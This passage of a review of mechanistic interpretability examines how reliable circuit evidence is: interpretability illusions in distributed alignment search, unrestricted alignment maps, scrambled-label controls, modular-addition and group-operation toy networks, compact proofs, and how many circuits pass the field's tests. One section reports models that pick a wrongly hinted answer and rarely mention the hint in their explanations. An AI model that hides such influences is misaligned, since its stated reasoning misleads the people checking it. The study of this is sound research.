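| The same, without the part that name movers don't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

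A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The MLP direction had a large effect only while it included a component that cannot affect later parts of the model, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual direction kept nearly all its effect in the equivalent tests. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

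The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. When the team replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They therefore expect such directions in almost any MLP that lies between two parts of a circuit, whatever the MLP has learned.

The same pattern appeared for facts. A patch along one direction in an MLP could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the direction's unread component, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights, often works on layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to interventions along a single direction. Such interventions can succeed through a normally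 inactive route, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

### The dispute over what counts as an illusion

Several developers of DAS replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the test of removing the unread part to *e*, which both sides accept as a genuine route in the small network. The output depends only on 2*d* + *e*. Removing the unread part of the direction *e*, which doesn't affect this sum, leaves 0.4 of *d* and 0.2 of *e*. Patching with this remainder has only 20% of the original effect. In the example above, the output would rise from −1 to −0.6 instead of to 1, so the test would wrongly classify *e* as an illusion.

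This calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it makes the loss smaller, because the rescaled patch moves the output all the way to 1. The test still fails with rescaling, because the remainder of the misleading direction points the same way and has the same effect. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as *e*. Neither version of the test can identify the genuine route in this network.

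Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that activations normally vary in ways that later parts of the network ignore, and that a direction representing something real will often include some of that variation. They agree that cases like the layer 8 MLP will be common, but see them as facts about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. In a language model, though, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues think the boundaries between these parts are meaningful because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs.

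The two sides also disagree about whether the experiment found anything. Wu and colleagues think it found no structure, because it reversed only 4.2% of predictions, while their own work on another model routinely reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of this circuit contribute to the answer, so one part that shifts the logit difference by almost half is significant even if it rarely reverses the answer. They seem right about the size of the effect. But anyone who followed the DAS convention of looking only at interchange accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction here, so the example is weaker evidence of a problem with DAS as its developers use it.

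The MLP might still contain two signals about name order that normally cancel each other, in which case the patch revealed a real signal by disturbing one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because it would require near-perfect cancellation in layer after layer, and because random weights give the same result. The result with random weights is the best evidence in the dispute, since untrained weights can't contain a learned signal. It shows that finding such a direction in an MLP is weak evidence about what the MLP learned, whether or not one calls the direction an illusion.

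Both sides could accept that the patch controls the output and that the unmodified network may get its answer another way. Lamsiyah and colleagues draw this distinction in their survey. They count an intervention with the predicted effect as only moderate evidence for a feature's role in a mechanism, and for stronger evidence they ask for further controls, including tests of alternative pathways.

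### When the map can be anything

DAS looks for a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. A map could bend and fold the space of activations in any reversible way. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow every such map, they can align any algorithm for a task with any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- Somebody could list the possible inputs one by one, as with finite pieces of text.
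- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The addition network shows why this is plausible. If its second layer has a unique activation for the inputs 2, 3, 4, a flexible enough map can label that activation "*S* = 5". When the researcher changes *S* to 7, the map only has to return an activation that makes the network output 11, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. Another map can label the same activation "*b* + *c* = 7" and do the same for the rival algorithm. Both algorithms then score 100%, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

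The proof shows only that such a map exists, and people might not be able to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made from reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, these maps were almost perfectly accurate in all three layers, including the third, where the accuracy of rotations had dropped. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

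They also tried the IOI task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the two names appear in the same order both times. The complex maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size and, less accurately, with the fully trained 31-million and 70-million models, which never learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task, and they imply that the map itself supplies some of the computation.

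The assumptions are fairly mild. Ignoring rounding, the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights. The third can fail in theory when a model has a very large vocabulary, but seems to hold in practice. Limiting the maps is therefore a stronger answer to the result than disputing the assumptions.

Researchers usually limit the map to rotations, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the 410-million model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model and roughly followed its performance, as one would hope. But they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may contribute to the answer. They also assume that the network represents each variable as one or a few directions, and there is evidence that some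 concepts are not represented this way. A restricted map may therefore miss real variables, while an unrestricted one finds whatever the researcher is looking for, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

A second check is to test the map on new data. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the complex map's accuracy on the IOI task was low, which suggests it had memorised facts about particular names. The earlier test sentences were also new, but they reused the training names, so they couldn't show whether the map depended on those names. Makelov and colleagues likewise found that DAS can overfit when its training sentences contain few names.

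Researchers can also report how complex a map must be to succeed. Simpler maps became sufficient as the 410-million-parameter model trained, so the complexity required does reflect something about learning. But researchers haven't agreed on how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map. They had the same argument about probes a few years earlier and never settled it.

A high score from DAS still has some value, but researchers should report it alongside the score on a copy of the network with random weights, as they should for labels and probes.

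### A control with the meaning removed

Random weights are one null model for a learned direction. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) adds another, which keeps the network and the fitting procedure but scrambles the labels. In the experiments, multiple-choice questions came after a false hint saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. With the hint, three models chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. They rarely mentioned the hint when explaining their choice, and Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the explanation still drew on the internal representation of it.

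In the most promising case, a learned direction recovered the hint with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In all three repetitions, editing activations along it had a larger effect than editing along random directions with matching geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, though it carried no information about which answer the hint had named. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the hint's content, even though the result would have been positive by the usual standard.

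The scrambled control is better than a random direction because the fitting procedure itself tends to find directions that matter to the network. This control can't prove that a variable is unused, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiment didn't establish its use. Researchers also need to compare the sizes of the edits. In a fourth model, one test did pass its control, but the edits differed in size, which could explain the result.

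### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why interpretability findings fail to generalise, sorts claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The lowest level of the hierarchy concerns association, or which things occur together. The next concerns intervention, or what happens on average when someone changes something. The highest concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't support a claim at a higher level without further assumptions.

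Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests. The table follows their account of what each claim needs:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These activations contain information about refusal | A probe predicts refusal from them |
| Changing these activations changes refusal | An intervention changes the refusal rate over a set of prompts |
| On this prompt, a certain change would have caused a refusal | A test on that prompt, with a statement of what stays fixed |
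| These parts are necessary | Removing them stops the behaviour, again with a statement of what stays fixed |
| This is *the* refusal mechanism | Evidence against every alternative within a stated class |
| The model uses refusal as an internal variable | Effects that are specific, carry over to new kinds of prompts, and combine correctly with other interventions |

Causal abstraction is most useful for the last row, because an algorithm predicts what will happen when a researcher changes several variables at once. In the addition network, she could set *S* from one source and *c* from another, and the output should be their sum. A direction that only pushes the output up or down would be unlikely to pass many such tests.

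The simplest counterfactual claims can be tested, though Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present. A researcher can run the same prompt on the same network with and without a change, whereas a doctor can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated at the same time. Choosing what to hold fixed is harder, since the effect of ablating the name movers depends on whether the backup heads are free to respond.

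Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often claims exceed their evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for example when a paper used activation patching to show an average effect and then referred to "the circuit". This estimate depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely. A paper with an overstated claim may still contain a sound experiment.

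In *Position*, a separate paper on causal claims, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that researchers state the assumptions that would make their evidence sufficient. None of the ten papers they examined closely had a section for this, although six discussed some of their assumptions. They also found no such section in 30 further papers, but their coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal one. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts. One assumption they list for activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Having to state this for a direction in an MLP would give a researcher a reason to patch the whole layer too, and in GPT-2 small that would have been enough to cast doubt on the result.

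## Small networks whose mechanism can be checked

Proposed mechanisms are easier to check in small networks. Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about Mary and John, so researchers who disagree about a test on it can't compare the result with a known mechanism. A network that adds two numbers below 113 is small enough that researchers can run all 12,769 possible inputs and study every weight. In the smallest networks, they can even list every circuit that passes a given test. They can also build a network whose algorithm they already know.

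### Networks compiled from programs

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A researcher might write a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Tracr then produces a transformer in which she knows which part carries out each step. She can run a circuit-finding method on this network and compare the circuit it finds with the known mechanism.

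Compiled networks let researchers measure how often a method supports a false explanation, which is very hard to measure elsewhere. This rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If a method reports a convincing circuit for 90% of correct explanations and 60% of incorrect ones, a convincing circuit has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

However, compiled weights look very different from trained ones. Most are zero, and each variable has its own place, so there is no superposition. Gupta and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a collection of test networks whose weights look more like those of an ordinary network. They trained the networks in the usual way but added a penalty whenever an interchange intervention gave a different result in the network than in a known program. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on harder ones, but a method that succeeds may still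 fail on a network that learned an algorithm nobody had thought of. To study that possibility, researchers need small networks whose algorithm was not specified in advance.

### Adding numbers by rotating them

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers.

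They claim that the network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. Choose a whole number *k*, called a frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points with the identities

 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

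 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. The final matrices give every possible answer *c* the score

 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The right answer scores 1, the highest value a cosine can take. With only one frequency, though, some wrong answer always comes very close. At *k* = 14, for example, an answer 8 too high scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer 8 too high scores 1.4.

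Nanda and colleagues had four lines of evidence, the first of which was regular waves throughout the network. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were noticeable in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. This pattern would be unexpected in a network that had memorised a table of answers, but many algorithms could use such waves.

Second, the weights that convert the neurons' activations into logits make the logits depend almost entirely on ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along these directions, sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*) accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation in the activations, which directly supports steps 2 and 3. Third, in 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in each neuron's activation.

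Finally, they replaced parts of the network with what those parts would compute if they followed the algorithm. Using the formulas in place of the 433 neurons' activations raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. If the formulas were a rough approximation to some other method, replacing the real activations with them should have worsened performance. The improvement from keeping only the ten directions makes sense if the formulas capture the computation and most of the remainder is noise.

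The explanation also helped with the puzzle of grokking. The network learned its training pairs early but could not add new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do throughout training if it used only the five frequencies it ended up with, and found that this started to improve after about 1,400 passes. The network was therefore building the algorithm gradually while it still relied on memorised answers. Its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly later, as the training procedure, which constantly shrinks the weights, removed what the network had memorised.

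### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that only some small transformers add numbers by this method, now known as the clock algorithm. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always weighted both numbers equally. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but only the one with ordinary attention used the clock algorithm.

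The other network took the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, all pairs that add up to the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. This is easier for a network without adjustable attention because it requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and neurons that set negative inputs to zero can easily compute absolute values.

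The two algorithms assign different scores:

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. On a twelve-hour clock with *k* = 1, both 10 + 3 and 1 + 12 equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the pizza algorithm gives 0.26 for the first and 0.97 for the second. The pizza algorithm fails completely on opposite numbers. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the circle. Using several circles compensates for this, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

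| Test | Network with ordinary attention | Network with constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Are the numbers on circles? | Yes | Yes |
| How similarly does the score respond to small changes in *a* and in *b*? (1 = identically) | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| How much does the right answer's score vary between pairs the same distance apart, relative to its overall variation? | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 100% | 91.4% |

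The pizza algorithm should produce a value near 1 on the second test, because averaging treats both numbers alike. It should produce a low value on the third. The circles were the first evidence for the clock algorithm, but they don't distinguish it from the pizza algorithm.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits, and the clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock algorithm might have accepted the 75% fit and blamed the rest on noise.

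These results refute the generalisation from Nanda and colleagues' network to similar ones, but not the explanation of that network itself, since it had ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once, and others that didn't use circles. Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it abruptly between the pizza algorithm and the one Nanda and colleagues described.

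*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that in both the clock and pizza networks, neurons with the same frequency form a group that favours a set of evenly spaced answers. A group with frequency 15 in one pizza network, for example, favours answers about four apart. Several groups with different spacings together single out one answer. This description and the earlier ones can all be right because they apply at different levels of detail. But working out which sums are hardest for a network still requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza.

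### Three accounts of one kind of network

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. Three teams have given three different explanations of how networks with one hidden layer learn to combine rearrangements.

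Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a generalisation of the clock algorithm. Every rearrangement of a set of objects has a matrix, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a possible answer *c*. If *c* is right, the final product leaves every object in place. The network checks this with the trace, the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. For an ordinary five-by-five matrix, the trace equals the number of objects left in place, so the right answer scores highest. With rotation matrices, the method becomes the clock algorithm.

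The evidence closely matched the four lines of evidence for the clock algorithm. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and using only these families cut the loss by 70%. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly as many as the two families need. Chughtai and colleagues could also extract the product matrices from the activations, and ablations had the predicted effects. This evidence seemed enough because it covered every stage of the computation, but the account didn't explain how neurons that add their inputs and replace a negative total with zero multiply matrices.

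In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues proposed that the neurons rule out answers instead. On their account, each neuron has a coset, such as the set of all rearrangements that put object 2 in position 1. The neuron is inactive when the right answer is in its coset. Otherwise it fires and favours the answers outside the coset. With enough neurons, only one answer is left. They found that the neurons' weights were almost constant within cosets, and when they changed the network in several ways, the results were consistent with their account.

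In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried the same changes on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the required kind, so the networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, rearrangements | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | over 99% |
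| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 4% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | over 99% |
| Replace the neurons' function with the absolute value | 100% | over 99% |
| Add noise that raises activations on average | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise that lowers them on average | 98% | 83% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction on networks that can use cosets and on networks that can't. The results therefore provide little evidence for the coset account, though different results could have counted against it.

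Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. In their account of the most common family of matrices, the network assigns a fixed number to each of the five positions and has a neuron (or a few that act as one) for every pairing of an object with a final position. The neuron for "object 2 ends in position 1" takes the number assigned to the position from which the second rearrangement fills position 1, and subtracts the number assigned to the position to which the first rearrangement sends object 2. If these are the same position, object 2 does end in position 1, the difference is zero and the neuron does not fire. If the difference is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the score of every answer that puts object 2 in position 1.

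The right answer never loses points, since all five of its differences are zero. A wrong answer's five differences also add up to zero, because each number is added once and subtracted once. But if the numbers are all different, at least one difference isn't zero, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer loses points.

This account shows how ordinary neurons can compute the answer without multiplying matrices. The answers that put object 2 in position 1 form one of Stander and colleagues' cosets, and the weights are combinations of entries in Chughtai and colleagues' matrices. The account also explains why networks learn the most common family far more often than another family whose matrices are the same size, which had puzzled researchers. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common family but 100 for the other.

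### Turning an explanation into a proof

The new account could also have been incomplete, so Wu and colleagues tested it with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A researcher who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. The proof is a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights and the explanation. This minimum must be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation can only weaken the result.

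In the version that Wu and colleagues used, the program has four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer beats its closest competitor.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the difference between the real and idealised networks' logits.
4. It counts the inputs on which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get these right.

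If the margin is 5 and the real network can reduce it by at most 3, the right answer still wins. If the real network could reduce it by as much as 6, the proof has to count the input as a failure, even if the network answers correctly.

A good proof has a tight bound, meaning one close to the true accuracy, and is compact, meaning the program needs few calculations. Either quality is easy to get alone. Running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding, and a lower bound of 0% needs no calculation.

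Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head and no neurons. According to their explanation, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
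|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Use the network's basic structure and ignore order | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but without using the fact that some quantities barely vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof is so much shorter because it only checks inputs with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on all the relevant simple inputs, it must also be right on the more varied ones made from the same numbers. The last two proofs are about equally long, so the difference between their bounds shows how much one extra piece of understanding improves the bound. Gross and colleagues also found that networks which matched the explanation more closely tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same type.

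This test distinguished between the accounts of the group networks. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. The proof based on cosets could not guarantee any accuracy above 0% for any of them. The proof based on their own account took about a third as long as running every input and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, with bounds near 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the rest. They examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from their account in specific ways, such as using different position numbers for different neurons. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had described, so checking for those properties could not have revealed that some of the networks worked differently.

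The result for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coset account leaves many weights unspecified and the proof has to assume the worst about them. Wu and colleagues, who were defending a rival explanation, wrote the proof and acknowledge that some of its assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic. They see proofs and interventions as complementary, because a failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation, while a tight, compact proof is strong evidence for one. A poor bound may only mean that nobody has found a better proof.

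### Why the proofs are hard to scale

Most explanations leave small differences between the idealised network and the real one. These often cancel out in practice, but a proof can't assume that they do. Suppose 100 parts of a network each shift a logit by up to 1 from what the explanation predicts. If the errors are independent, they will typically add up to about 10 or less, but a proof has to allow for 100. The network's answer would therefore be safe in practice with a margin of 30, but the proof couldn't guarantee it.

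The problem gets worse when one part feeds into another, because the errors then multiply. Gross and colleagues found this even in a single attention head. When they simplified each of its matrices separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such noise stays small in a deep network. Replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical error might help, but it would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

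Progress since then has mostly come from explaining other small networks. Wu and colleagues cite their own work on groups and a study of modular addition by Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024). That study found that the neurons approximate an integral by adding up many small contributions, which let the team put an upper limit on the network's error with far fewer calculations than running it on every pair of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method can evaluate any causal explanation, whatever technique produced it. But the explanation has to be nearly complete, and no circuit described in a large language model is close to complete.

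### What small networks can show about large ones

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish *strong universality*, in which networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, from *weak universality*, in which they follow common principles but differ in the details. Their results supported only the weak version, because the random starting weights affected which matrices a network learned and in what order. The pizza algorithm is further evidence against the strong version. A mechanism found in a small network is therefore a hypothesis about a large one and has to be tested there.

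Small networks are more useful as evidence about methods. The group networks have only one hidden layer and 14,400 possible inputs, yet periodic weights, well-fitting formulas and successful ablations did not reveal the gaps in the first account of them. The same kinds of evidence should count for less in a language model, where researchers can check far less of the computation. The group tasks may be unusually misleading, because groups have so much mathematical structure that several descriptions of one network can all be nearly right, but nobody has shown that language is less prone to this problem.

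In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They graded their evidence by model size. They described it as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, because ablating the heads reduced in-context learning. For larger models with MLP layers, the evidence was correlational. The heads appeared at about the same point in training as a sharp improvement in in-context learning, but another mechanism that formed at the same time could have caused the improvement.

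Another approach is to make a language model easier to check. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which a researcher can trace by hand. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

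One circuit closes a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has only nine connections. Ablating everything outside the circuits left performance on the tasks largely intact, while ablating the circuits severely damaged it.

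A second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, led to a riskier test. The model detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. If this is correct, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as unnested, while an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it add too many closing brackets. Both errors occurred in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way, although any method based on an average would have the same weakness.

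Gao and colleagues caution that they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, so the team doesn't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

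They have therefore started to connect sparse models to ordinary ones with learned maps called bridges. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in an ordinary model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. As with directions found by DAS, control over the output doesn't show that the ordinary model normally produces quotation marks in the same way as the sparse one.

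## Whether two analyses find the same circuit

Two researchers who look for the circuit behind the same behaviour in the same model may find different ones. One of them may have made a mistake, but both circuits may also pass every test the field uses. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would single out one value for it. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if only that explanation passes the stated tests. If several explanations pass, the tests can't help a researcher choose between them, because each predicted a pass and the likelihood ratio between any two is 1.

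### Every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations pass. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation of this network consists of some logic gates and the location of each gate in the network. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

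The team tried the two usual approaches in interpretability research. In the circuit-first approach, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of about 536 ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. In the algorithm-first approach, they used interchange interventions to search for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate values of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and the team found 159 ways to map them onto its neurons.

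The readings multiply because a single neuron can be read as more than one logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, and so is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if the researcher counts anything above 0 as "true", and an AND gate if she counts only 2. Both readings fit its activation on every input. Later neurons rule out some readings, since their gates have to follow from the earlier ones, but in this network hundreds remained per circuit.

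The totals overstate the disagreement. Adding one idle connection to a circuit makes it count as a second circuit, and a network can hold the same value in two places, so some of these explanations could be true together. The circuit-first route also tested only whether a circuit works by itself. A completeness test like Wang and colleagues', which removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model, would probably have eliminated some of the 85. The algorithm-first result is harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms got perfect scores on a test that intervenes on the network.

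As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm-first explanation, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the team skipped circuits that included most of the network.

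Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, have fewer explanations than their size would suggest. However, the team also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in language models, but think that anyone who believes it will should show why.

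### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One response is that it doesn't matter whether two analyses find the same circuit. Physicists can describe the same system with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think this view settles the dispute over directions found by distributed alignment search, since the method's developers can say that their directions control the output.

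Whether this is good enough depends on what the researcher will do with the explanation. If two explanations predict the same result for every intervention that anyone will ever make, she can use either. But if the model has a second copy of a circuit that produces an unwanted behaviour, disabling only the copy she found won't stop the behaviour. So she needs to know about the alternative, even though she doesn't need a unique explanation.

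Another response is to make the tests stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in a full version of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify leaving any part out. They also suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

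### Thousands of analyses of one model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can analyse the same model in many ways and see how often the conclusion changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this with the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small. The work was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit would be a natural part of that documentation, but it would be of little use if a second analyst with the same tools would have reported an incompatible one.

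The study used a design from psychology called a multiverse analysis, which runs every combination of defensible choices. There were seven choices:

- how to score connections;
- which ablation to use;
- how to corrupt the sentences;
- how to measure a circuit's quality;
- where to set the quality threshold;
- which wording to use;
- which random sample of sentences to use.

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before the main run. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed).

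The main result is the flip rate, the probability that two analyses chosen at random give different claims. If *N* is the number of analyses and *n* is the number that give a particular claim, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all claims) ÷ *N*(*N* − 1)

Suppose the claim is "early" in five of ten analyses, "late" in three and "middle" in two. The sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28, and *N*(*N* − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%. If nine analyses agreed and one differed, the rate would be 20%, the limit Mahale had set in advance. With nine possible claims and thousands of analyses, the rate can't go above about 89%.

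The actual flip rate was 73.2%. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of the analyses, was that the circuit is distributed and mainly in the early layers. The second most common, made in 28.5%, was that it is sparse and mainly in the late layers. Standardising the measure of quality reduced the flip rate to 59.4%, but standardising any other single choice left it above 70%. Changing the random sample of sentences made almost no difference.

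### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, which accounts for much of the disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. It was almost the same, 27.1%, when the claim mentioned only layers. Both rates are still above the 20% limit, but they are much less alarming than 73.2%.

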